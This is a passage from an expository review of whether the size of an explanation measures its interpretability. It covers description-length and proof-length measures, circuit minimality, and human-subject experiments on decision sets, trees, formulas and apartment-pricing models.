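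The paper also explains why matching the network's outputs with few components per input is not enough. For every input, one could invent a component that gives the right output on that input alone, then add a final component that makes the total equal the network's weights. Each input would then need exactly one component, and the outputs would match perfectly across the dataset, but the components would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works.

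To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay about the same when they switch off the unneeded components in any combination, fully or partly. The lookup table fails this requirement because leaving some of the other invented components on would disrupt the output. Training enforces the requirement by searching for the most damaging combinations, but the finished decomposition meets it only in part. The KL divergence between the altered and original outputs, which is zero for a perfect match, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some sets of supposedly unneeded components matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because it could rule out short descriptions that are right in almost every case anyone cares about.

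Bushnaq and colleagues also call the description length of the weights "merely a proxy measure" for what they want, a short description of the computation. The formula assigns the same description length to two rank-one pieces even if one interacts with the rest of the network in a far more complicated way. The researchers say that finding a general measure of a piece's computational simplicity remains an open problem.

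### Proof length

The measures above score brevity and accuracy separately, and someone has to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect the two by turning an explanation into a proof. They write a program that computes a number from the model's weights, and they prove that the model's accuracy is at least that number. They then score the explanation on the proof's length, which they approximate by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, and on its tightness, which is how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

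As a test case, Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task called Max-of-K. Each network had one layer with a single attention head, a part that moves information between positions in the input. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. They studied one network closely and found that its head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. Summary statistics supported the same account in the other networks.

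They then compared 102 ways of proving a bound, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the "mean+diff trick" | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs gave looser bounds because they treat parts of the model separately. Suppose the correct answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of contributions from two parts of the model, which both depend on the same input number. For some numbers the contributions are +5 and −3, and for others they are −3 and +5, so the lead is always 2. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately adds −3 and −3 to get a lower bound of −6, so it cannot rule out a wrong answer even though the model never gives one. Checking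 every number would avoid this but make the proof longer.

The mean+diff trick reduces this loss. If one part depends mostly on the shared number, the proof moves that part's average for each number into the other part before finding the worst cases. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy with a proof of about the same length. The improvement came from knowing which parts of the model vary with which inputs, and proof length does not measure that knowledge.

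Gross and colleagues also tested whether more faithful explanations give tighter bounds when proof length stays fixed. Several of their short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. This assumption is approximately true in all 151 networks, and the bounds tended to be tighter in networks where it was more accurate. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

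They report that shorter proofs also go with more understanding, which they measure by how many free parameters the explanation leaves unexplained. This evidence is weaker because a proof has to cover whatever the explanation leaves free, so proof length and the number of unexplained parameters would tend to rise together even if neither had much to do with a person's understanding.

Scoring an explanation by both proof length and tightness has a clear advantage over counting its parts. An explanation that omits important behaviour can have a shorter proof, but the proof then gives a lower guarantee. The guarantee falls only slightly if the omitted behaviour is rare, however harmful it is. The guarantee also applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, which in this experiment gave every sequence equal weight.

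Noise is the main obstacle to extending compact proofs to larger models. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices behind the attention scores, each simplification introduced a small error. The proof had to assume that these errors combined in the worst way, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in real networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list later work that uses compact proofs, including a study of networks that learn group operations, but say that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

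### Bits of surprise

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones, so that errors count as unrelated unless someone shows otherwise. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, proposed a way to score explanations of this kind in 2024. Hilton's method, surprise accounting, measures surprise in bits: an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. The score of an explanation is

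bits of surprise in the explanation itself + bits of surprise that remain once we accept it.

A lower total is better. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If we expected it to do no better than a coin, this carries 1,000 bits of surprise. The following explanations are invented to show how the totals behave:

| Explanation | Its own bits | Probability it gives each correct answer | Remaining bits | Total |
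|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Short | 150 | 95% | 74 | 224 |
| Medium | 200 | 99% | 15 | 215 |
| Long | 400 | 100% | 0 | 400 |
| List of all the answers | 1,000 | 100% | 0 | 1,000 |

The score adds an explanation's length to a penalty for what it omits, measured in the same unit, whereas a plain count of length doesn't include omissions. An explanation that says nothing scores as poorly as one that lists every answer. Of the short, medium and long explanations, the medium one scores best, even though the long one is more accurate. The sum resembles Rissanen's principle of minimum description length, applied to a fact about a network instead of a dataset.

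The amount of surprise depends on what we expected beforehand. If we had expected each answer to be right with probability 90%, the network's success would have been only 152 bits of surprise, and even the short explanation would have added more surprise than it removed. Surprise accounting therefore needs an agreed starting expectation, just as description length needs an agreed code. It also treats equally probable surprises alike, regardless of how much they matter to the people who use the network.

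### When a circuit counts as minimal

Whatever the unit, a researcher who reports a small explanation usually wants to know whether a smaller one exists. For circuits, the answer depends on what "minimal" means. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four notions and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six parts:

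- *v*₁ outputs *x*₂.
- *v*₂ and *v*₃ both output *x*₁.
- *v*₄ and *v*₅ both output *x*₁ XOR *x*₂.
- *v*₆ always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts output 1. The two copies of *x*₁ cancel, as do the two copies of *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, so the network's output is always *x*₂. Each circuit below also outputs *x*₂ on every input:

| Notion | What it requires | Example | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
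| Quasi-minimal | At least one part whose removal breaks the match | *v*₁ to *v*₅ | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the match | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the match | *v*₂, *v*₄ | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | *v*₁ | 1 |

A paper could therefore report a "minimal" circuit of five parts when one part would be enough. The example also shows why even the smallest circuit may not be the right explanation. The circuit of *v*₂ and *v*₄ computes *x*₂ indirectly, by combining *x*₁ with *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, while *v*₁ copies *x*₂. The full network contains both routes, so choosing *v*₁ because it is smaller explains the output correctly but leaves the other five parts unexplained.

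Stronger notions of minimality take more work to reach. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a number of checks that grows logarithmically with the network's size, or about 10 checks for 1,000 parts. To find a locally minimal circuit, the algorithm repeatedly tries removing every part until no removal works, which can take on the order of a million checks. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass through the parts finds a subset-minimal circuit if the match is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a matching circuit never breaks the match. The toy network fails this condition because adding *v*₂ to *v*₁ breaks the match.

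Finding the smallest circuit of all is harder still. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable even for multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help. They introduced quasi-minimality as a more modest goal that an algorithm can reach quickly. These results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. Hadad and colleagues, for example, used an indirect search that sometimes found a provably smallest circuit in small image classifiers. But the circuit sizes reported for large models are generally upper limits, since a better search might find a smaller circuit.

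The size of a minimal circuit also depends on how strictly it has to match the model. In networks that classify MNIST digits, Hadad and colleagues first looked for circuits that matched the model on sampled inputs. These averaged 12.6 neurons, but only 19% of them still matched the model within a set tolerance when the inputs could vary slightly in any direction. Circuits proven to do so averaged 15.8 neurons, and requiring a proof raised the search time from under a second to about ten minutes.

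### Tree paths that are longer than the reasons

Even in a decision tree, where a reader can see everything, the natural explanation of a decision, the path from the top of the tree to the leaf, can be longer than necessary. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. In the loan tree from the first section, an applicant with a high income and a guarantor but no clean repayment record follows a path of three questions. The income and the guarantor are a sufficient reason for approval, so the answer about the repayment record is redundant.

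*No silver bullet* (2023) cites a proof that in some decision trees a path tests every feature when a single one would be a sufficient reason for the outcome. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions, and the tree asks about them in order. An applicant who meets only the tenth follows a path of ten questions, but the tenth answer alone guarantees approval.

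Real trees have the same problem. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, *No silver bullet* found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were redundant. It also measured redundancy in trees from two widely used programs and in rule lists from a third. Results varied between datasets, and some paths had no redundancy. The highest average redundancy on any dataset was about 60% for trees from the program Interpretable AI and about 50% for the rule lists.

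The average path length therefore overstates how much a reader needs to know to justify a decision. *No silver bullet* concludes that even supposedly interpretable models need software to explain them, because most people could not find the shorter reasons by inspection. The paper did not test this on readers. For trees, at least, the software is fast. The shorter reason is the better answer to "why did I get the loan?", but a reader may still need the path to follow the tree's procedure or to predict its decision about another applicant.

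### Simplicity as one virtue among several

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science to list qualities that make one explanation better than another. These include simplicity, accuracy, consistency, the ability to connect different observations, and success on observations that weren't used to form the explanation. They distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. An autoencoder's L0 measures the first kind and its description length measures the second. They consider counting entities the weakest of the three, partly because it gives simple and complicated entities equal weight.

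Their argument for including simplicity at all uses the example of a full record of a network's calculations on an input. The record is completely accurate, its claims are testable, and it describes the actual causes of the output. But it compresses nothing, and few people would call it a good explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give equal prominence to two other virtues, success on new observations and being hard to vary. They take the second from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity, which they express as the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. An explanation with adjustable parts that don't affect its predictions does badly on this test, because removing those parts would make it simpler without making it less accurate. But "always approve" could pass the test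 as an account of the loan model, just as it could score best under a penalty on leaves.

The framework doesn't specify how to weigh the virtues against each other, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the right trade-off depends on what a researcher wants the explanation for. They also consider it an open question which simplicity measure to use for interpretability. One of their examples shows why virtues other than simplicity matter. Two teams studied networks trained on the same mathematical task and produced explanations that each seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. Comparing the lengths of the explanations could not settle which mechanism the network used. Researchers would need to run an experiment on the network where the two explanations predict different results.

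## Experiments on how well people can use larger and smaller explanations

A computer can calculate a description length or a proof length, but simulatability depends on readers, so researchers test it by giving people an explanation and a question with a right answer. If explanation size is a good proxy for simulatability, people should answer faster or more accurately when the explanation is smaller.

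### Lines, chunks and repetitions

Lage and colleagues ran six such experiments on decision sets, each with 150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In three of the experiments, each decision set gave the foods an imaginary alien would like in different circumstances, with lines such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables". In the other three, it gave the medicines that would treat the alien's symptoms. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge of food or medicine. They wrote the decision sets by hand to control each kind of complexity.

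Every participant did three tasks. In simulation, they recommended a food or medicine that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether that verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different.

One pair of experiments varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each line's conclusion (2 or 5). Another pair varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5) and whether the chunks had names. A named chunk had its own line of definition, while an unnamed one appeared in full wherever it applied. The last pair varied how many times the facts about the alien appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times). The estimated effects on the time to reach a correct answer were:

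| Change | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming the chunks | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Lage and colleagues corrected for the 66 tests they ran, so a result needs a p-value below about 0.0008 to count as significant. Both effects of chunks are significant in both settings, and the effect of repetition is significant in neither. The effects of lines and terms are significant in only one setting. That setting is recipes in the paper's text, but the small p-values are under medicines in its table. Several other results have the same mismatch, so the labels are probably swapped in either the text or the table. The mismatch matters little for lines, because the estimates for the two settings are close and the weaker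 one still has a p-value of 0.003.

A single chunk therefore took readers about as long as six lines, and counting rules wouldn't show this. But the comparison isn't quite even, because readers could skip any line that didn't apply to their alien, whereas the researchers designed the questions so that readers had to work out every chunk. Readers may have spent the six seconds on a necessary step in the reasoning and the one second glancing at a line before moving on.

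The name "clean repayment record" made the loan model's decision set shorter, but in this experiment names slowed readers down by 8 to 13 seconds. The researchers had expected them to save time. The definitions took up three extra lines on average, which would explain only about three seconds of the delay. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather resolve a question in one long line than in two short ones. Readers may also have had too little practice. Each named chunk appeared only twice in the rules, and the terms changed between questions, so readers couldn't learn a name and benefit from it later, as a loan officer who uses "clean repayment record" every day could.

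None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The number of terms in each conclusion came closest, with a p-value of 0.011 in one setting. These results are weak evidence that size has no effect on accuracy, because the instructions put accuracy first and speed second, so readers who found a decision set difficult could take longer. In pilot studies with a time limit, accuracy was much lower.

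The type of question mattered more than the size of the decision set. In the experiments that varied the number of lines, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 to 9 seconds. Participants also answered counterfactual questions significantly less accurately. Their difficulty ratings followed the same pattern as their response times, but they earned more per hour if they finished faster, which may have affected how they felt about the harder questions.

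The sample was also unusual because participants had to answer a full set of three practice questions correctly to enter the analysis. After a few further exclusions, only 367 of the 900 recruits remained. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), the conference version of the work, attributes the high number of exclusions to testing laypeople on models designed for experts. The results therefore describe people who were already fairly good at following rules. The excluded majority might have made more mistakes as the rules grew longer.

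### Steps instead of parts

If readers skip the parts that don't apply, a better measure might count only the work a particular question requires. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested such a measure in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They counted the operations a computer performs to run the model on one input.

In their example, a single decision tree needs 17 operations on one input and 32 on another. The input that needs 17 reaches a leaf after five questions, and the input that needs 32 reaches one after ten. At each question the program fetches the node, checks whether it is a leaf, and makes the comparison. At the leaf it only has to fetch and check. The total is therefore

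3 × (number of questions) + 2.

For trees, then, the number of operations depends only on the path length. For the lender in the first section, the formula gives 8 operations for an applicant whose case takes two questions to settle and 11 for one whose case takes three.

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online. Each worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three hidden units. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers yes if the total is high enough. Participants saw the tree as a diagram, and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each calculation. They first worked out the model's answer for one input. Then they had to say what the answer would be if one number in the input changed slightly, this time without blanks to fill in. Of the 1,000, 930 passed an attention check and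 said they had fully tried. Their scores were:

| Task | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 77% | 64% | 60% | 50% |
| "What if" | 77% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| Both correct | 64% | 46% | 36% | 25% |

On the "what if" task, participants did not do significantly better than chance with the neural network after correction for multiple tests. They could simulate the network better than chance, and the gap between the network and the logistic regression on the simulation task was not significant.

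With all three kinds of model, people took longer when there were more operations, partly because the worksheets led them through the operations one at a time. Trees were the only kind for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations grew. The operation counts of the regressions and the networks did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of the kind of model. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a simulation. But no tree or regression in the study was that large, so 100 operations can't be taken as a general limit on what people can follow.

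Other work on trees also suggests that the path a reader follows matters more than the size of the whole tree. In a 2016 survey, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues found that the most important factor was how deep into the tree a reader had to go to answer a question. This depth depends on the question as well as the tree, so no score computed from the tree alone can fully capture it.

The best proxy for interpretability may also vary between datasets. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage used people's performance to help determine which model the search algorithm chose. The results showed trends towards different proxies on different datasets. Slack and colleagues mention the number of nodes and the average path length as examples. A proxy that a researcher picks in advance may therefore suit only some datasets.

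### Some steps are harder than others

Slack and colleagues give every operation the same weight, so checking whether a number exceeds a threshold counts as much as multiplying −218 by 0.2. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, estimated separate weights from people's answers.

They generated 1,000 random mathematical formulas and put questions about them in an online survey. Some questions asked for the output of a formula on a given input, or for the graph that matched it. Others asked about its behaviour, such as whether it stayed within bounds as one variable changed. The survey drew 334 respondents, who answered eight multiple-choice questions each and said how confident they were. The researchers grouped formulas with the same counts and scored each group by the share of correct answers multiplied by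 the average confidence. They then fitted this equation, which gives a percentage:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × symbols − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings.

Non-arithmetic operations are powers, roots, sines and cosines. A nesting is one of them applied directly to another.

The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ has seven symbols and three operations, and it scores 76.2. The formula sin(cos(*x*)) has only three symbols but scores 66.2, because both of its operations are non-arithmetic and one is nested inside the other. A plain count of symbols would rank the two formulas in the opposite order. Adding another variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while applying a cosine to a formula that already begins with a sine lowers it by 8.6, about as much as nine or ten further additions.

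The exact weights are uncertain, because they come from 73 groups of formulas and the equation accounted for only about 55% of the variation in groups it had not been fitted to. The score also mixes performance with confidence, so a type of formula that people felt unsure about would score badly even if they answered correctly. The small weight on symbols is slightly misleading too, because each operation also counts as a symbol.

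Virgolin and colleagues then used the equation in place of size in a program that searches for formulas to fit data. At comparable points in the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, the formulas it found were at least as accurate as those found by minimising size. The researchers call them "arguably more interpretable", which is a weaker claim than saying that readers did better with them. A search algorithm can also exploit errors in a fitted score, just as it can exploit errors in a count.

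### The same rules in a different layout

A count of rules or symbols also doesn't measure how they are presented. In their pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that speed and accuracy changed with the colour of the text, whether the rules appeared as a list or as paragraphs, and whether a rule began with its condition or its conclusion. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) measured the effect of layout while keeping the rules the same.

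The experiment used 18 rules that predicted the risk of an invented disease from the levels of eight minerals in the body. Each rule had at most three conditions. One group of participants saw the rules as ordinary text. Three other groups saw them in a table with one column per mineral, so that all the conditions on calcium, for example, were together. The conditions in the table appeared as text for one of these groups, as small graphics for another, and as both for the third. The analysis covered 303 people.

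In one task, participants found the rules that matched a partly described patient and gave the most common prediction among those rules. This took over 40 seconds on average with ordinary text, and 18 to 19 seconds less with any of the tables. Accuracy was close to 100% in every group. In another task, participants identified what the rules for high risk or low risk had in common, which took 7 to 11 seconds less with the tables.

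Changing the layout while keeping the same number of rules and conditions saved about twice as much time as going from ten lines to two did in the alien experiments. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but a researcher who compares two explanations by size could easily draw the wrong conclusion if one has a better layout.

Earlier studies compared different explanation formats. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules on a credit-scoring problem. According to Lage and colleagues, people preferred the tables and answered more accurately with them. But Yuan and colleagues cite one older experiment in which trees supported decisions better than tables, and another in which structured text did better than both.

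Cognitive fit theory, which the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, may reconcile these findings. It holds that people do best when the format suits the task. Tables suit looking up a single case, such as one applicant's decision, while trees suit questions about relationships, such as whether everyone without a guarantor is refused. Huysmans and colleagues added that size affects performance separately from this fit. If so, comparing sizes is most informative when the explanations share a format and people use them for the same task.

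### A small tree against a large one

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) came close to such a comparison in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*. They asked 186 people to play a soldier at a checkpoint who must classify approaching vehicles as civilian or hostile. The classification depends on whether the driver is alone, whether the vehicle slows down, and whether there are other signs of a threat.

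A third of the participants learned a sparse tree, which classifies a vehicle with several occupants as civilian without further questions. If the driver is alone, the tree classifies a vehicle that does not slow down as hostile, and it uses other signs only if the vehicle does slow down. Another third learned a complete tree, which always uses all three questions, and the rest learned a table that lists a risk for each of the eight combinations of answers. All three give the same classification in all eight cases, so the sparse tree leaves out only redundant questions, and fidelity cannot explain any difference in performance.

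Participants studied their explanation for three minutes and then classified vehicles in videos. Each vehicle arrived after 17 to 28 seconds. Participants continued until they had classified each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which takes at least 40 attempts. Later, without warning, they had to reproduce the explanation from memory.

| Measure | Sparse tree | Complete tree | Table |
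|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, by the paper's count | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Median attempts needed | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median time spent on feedback | 136 s | 198 s | 227 s |
| Average error rate | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Reproduced perfectly from memory | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

The sparse tree did better on every measure. Keller and colleagues call all the effects large in their abstract, but label most of them small or medium in the paper's tables. The strongest effects were on recall and time spent on feedback, both when the tree was compared with the table. The effect on errors was small, at about three percentage points. These results are still better evidence for size as a measure of interpretability than the alien experiments, because the smaller explanation improved accuracy as well as speed.

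However, the number of parameters did not fully predict how well people could recall an explanation. The complete tree and the table have eight parameters each, and people learned and applied them about equally well, but far more people could reproduce the complete tree. Recall of both also varied with participants' numeracy, while recall of the sparse tree did not.

Some participants replaced the explanation with a shorter rule of their own, which was to shoot if the driver is alone and there is at least one other sign of hostility. One user of the sparse tree, eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table reported doing this. For them, the number of parameters on the screen overstated the size of the explanation they used. An explanation may be easier to use than its size suggests if readers can see how to shorten it.

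### Lists of concepts for images

Researchers have also studied how many concepts people can handle in explanations of image classifiers. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "red bill" or "solid back pattern", and then classifies the image from those scores. Some of these models use thousands of concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) concluded from experiments with people that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, add that the users in that work preferred a handful of concepts per explanation.

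Panousis and Marcos ran a study with 50 participants and eight models that classify birds. Participants saw the concepts a model had marked as present in an image and how much each contributed to the classification. They then rated how likely the model was to have identified the bird correctly. Panousis and Marcos call the average rating for each model "trust".

Across the eight models, trust correlated with sparsity at 0.63, which was not significant, and with precision, the share of listed concepts that were in the image, at 0.94. The Clarity score, which combines sparsity, precision and the model's accuracy, correlated with trust at 0.97, and leaving sparsity out of the score made little difference. For a picture of a cactus wren, one model listed 12 concepts, 6 of them correct, and another listed 27, 2 of them correct. The shorter list is more useful here, but mainly because more of its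 concepts are correct.

These correlations need caution because they cover only eight models. The models also belong to two families with very different average trust, and that difference could account for much of the pattern. In addition, the trust score measures how confident people were that the model was right, not how often they judged this correctly. Trust correlated negatively with the models' accuracy (−0.47), although this was not significant either.

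A neural network can also be made sparse only in its final layer. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) fits a sparse linear model to the features that a trained network computes, so that each decision depends on fewer of them. In its experiments, people had to simulate the model, detect spurious correlations and examine misclassified cases. The paper concludes that sparse final layers can make networks easier to debug. However, a sparse final layer doesn't simplify how the rest of the network computes the features, so someone who can add up five of them may still be wrong about what each one responds to.

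### How far the results extend

In these experiments, the best predictor of how long people take is the number of steps needed to answer the question, with difficult steps weighted more heavily. The total number of rules or nodes predicts time less well because readers skip what they don't need. The evidence on accuracy is less consistent. Larger explanations led to more errors at the checkpoint and in the trees that Slack and colleagues tested, but did not detectably increase errors in the alien experiments. The housing study in the next section also found that people simulated a longer model less accurately.

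These experiments tested only small explanations. The alien experiments stopped at ten lines and five chunks, the checkpoint trees used at most three questions, and even the rule sets in the layout study had only 18 rules. If each line added one second, a decision set of 1,000 lines would take about 17 minutes longer to use than a very short one, but people would probably give up or search for keywords well before then. Nobody in these studies tried to simulate a circuit with hundreds of edges or a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features, so the results give little basis for choosing between two such circuits or two such autoencoders by size.

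The artificial tasks also kept participants from using what they already knew, which matters in practice. Yuan and colleagues first tried rules about diabetes, but participants could answer by intuition and hardly looked at the rules, so the final version used minerals and an invented disease. A doctor would use the same intuition to notice a rule that makes no medical sense. If a longer explanation gives an expert more chances to notice one, an experiment about aliens cannot show that benefit. Keller and colleagues used a realistic task, but only two of their 186 participants had served as professional soldiers.

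Most of these studies also cannot show whether a short explanation is true. Except in the work on images, the explanation was either the model itself or a description that the researchers had invented the model to match. The smaller explanations therefore left out nothing the model did, so participants could not be misled by an omission. Shortening an explanation of a real neural network often means leaving something out.

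Tasks that ask about one case at a time may also favor short explanations more than tests of other kinds of understanding would. In a study that Lage and colleagues cite, Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2013) varied how complete a recommendation system's explanations were and whether everything in them was true. They found that completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked.

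Slack and colleagues defend simulation as a minimum requirement, using the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a model. The lawyer may need to check that the score is correct and argue about how it would change if a fact about the client were different. An explanation of any size is inadequate for the lawyer if it doesn't allow this. But a lawyer who can do both may still not know whether the model treats other defendants differently.

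## Experiments on which explanations people accept and whether they catch mistakes

A lawyer who can calculate a client's risk score still has to decide whether to believe it. A small explanation might make a model easier to simulate without helping readers accept its correct predictions or reject its wrong ones.

### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they filed their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Participants, again from Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a model. The small version of the model was

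price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The large version kept these terms and added six features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Each version accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Some participants saw the formula, while others learned how many features the model used but not how it combined them.

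The researchers rounded the model's prices to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception, tested people on apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Everyone also saw all eight facts about each apartment. The groups therefore differed only in how the model was displayed, so neither version had an advantage in accuracy.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including 252 who had no model. Participants with a model practiced on ten apartments, with the real prices revealed, and then went through twelve more. For each of these twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten of the twelve were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overpriced them because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the rest of the apartment.

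| Average in the first experiment | Two features, visible | Eight features, visible | Two features, hidden | Eight features, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's price | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 |
| Distance of own estimate from the model's price | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 |
| Error of own estimate | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 |
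| Own estimate for an overpriced apartment (model: $1.5 million) | $1.48 million | $1.38 million | $1.36 million | $1.25 million |

The first three rows cover the ten ordinary apartments. The small visible model was clearly the easiest to simulate, which agrees with the experiments in the previous section. But people who saw it followed its prices no more closely than people who saw the large hidden model. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model's average error on these apartments was about $180,000. Participants without any model had an average error of $331,000, so having a model affected accuracy far more than the model's size or visibility did.

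The last row is about a made-up apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The small formula prices it at $1,516,000. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's price than those who could not, so they corrected the mistake less.

The other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000, but the small model predicted $1.19 million, which was 83% too high. The large model predicted about $1.1 million, so this was the one apartment for which the two models' predictions were not matched. Participants with no model made smaller errors on this apartment than participants with one, and those who saw a formula made larger errors than those who did not. However, the estimates of those who saw a formula were not significantly closer to the model's price, so the evidence that seeing the formula does harm depends here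 on whether one measures error or closeness to the model's price.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case people had missed mistakes only because New York prices were unfamiliar. The main results were the same.

### Number of features or visibility?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mostly compared the small visible model with the large hidden one, which changes two things at once. Their statistical tables also separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of showing the formula. Converted to standard deviations, the differences are:

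| Outcome | Experiment | Two features or eight | Formula visible or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's price | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| | 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Correction of the price with three bathrooms | 1 | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| | 3 | 0.23 | 0.01 (not significant) |

The number of features had the most influence on how well people could simulate the model, but its effect depended on whether they could see the formula. When the formula was visible, having two features instead of eight reduced the average error by $129,000, compared with $33,000 when it was hidden. People were slightly worse at guessing the eight-feature model's predictions when they could see its formula. A long formula apparently didn't help people who couldn't or wouldn't do the arithmetic.

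The results on correcting mistakes are less consistent. Whether people could see the model's formula mattered more than the number of features in the first two experiments, but in the third it had no detectable effect and only the number of features mattered. None of these effects is large. The average estimates in the first two experiments also suggest that people corrected the small model somewhat less than the large one, whether or not they could see the formula. If so, people were more likely to accept a mistake from the model that was easier to simulate.

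Showing the formula did not help people follow the model on ordinary apartments either. In the first experiment, their estimates were about $12,000 further from the model's price when the formula was visible, a small but significant difference. Participants reported more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This difference did not recur in the second experiment, and people's estimates did not reflect it in either experiment. A survey of people's confidence could therefore favour the smaller explanation even though people use it no better than the larger one.

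The third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured reliance on the model in another way. Participants first priced all twelve apartments without knowing that there would be a model. They then saw the model's prices and could revise their own. The measure, called weight of advice, is

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|.

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a model's price of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. Attributing the hidden model's prices to a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

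In a pilot for this experiment, people gave their first estimate for each apartment just before they saw the model's price. Those who had the small visible model soon began to give first estimates closer to the model's prices, probably because they had learned its formula. For ordinary apartments, this is a benefit of a small explanation, since the formula is more accurate than most people's guesses. But someone who has learned the formula may also have learned to overvalue bathrooms, and would then have no independent estimate to check the model's price against.

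### Why a visible formula might hide a mistake

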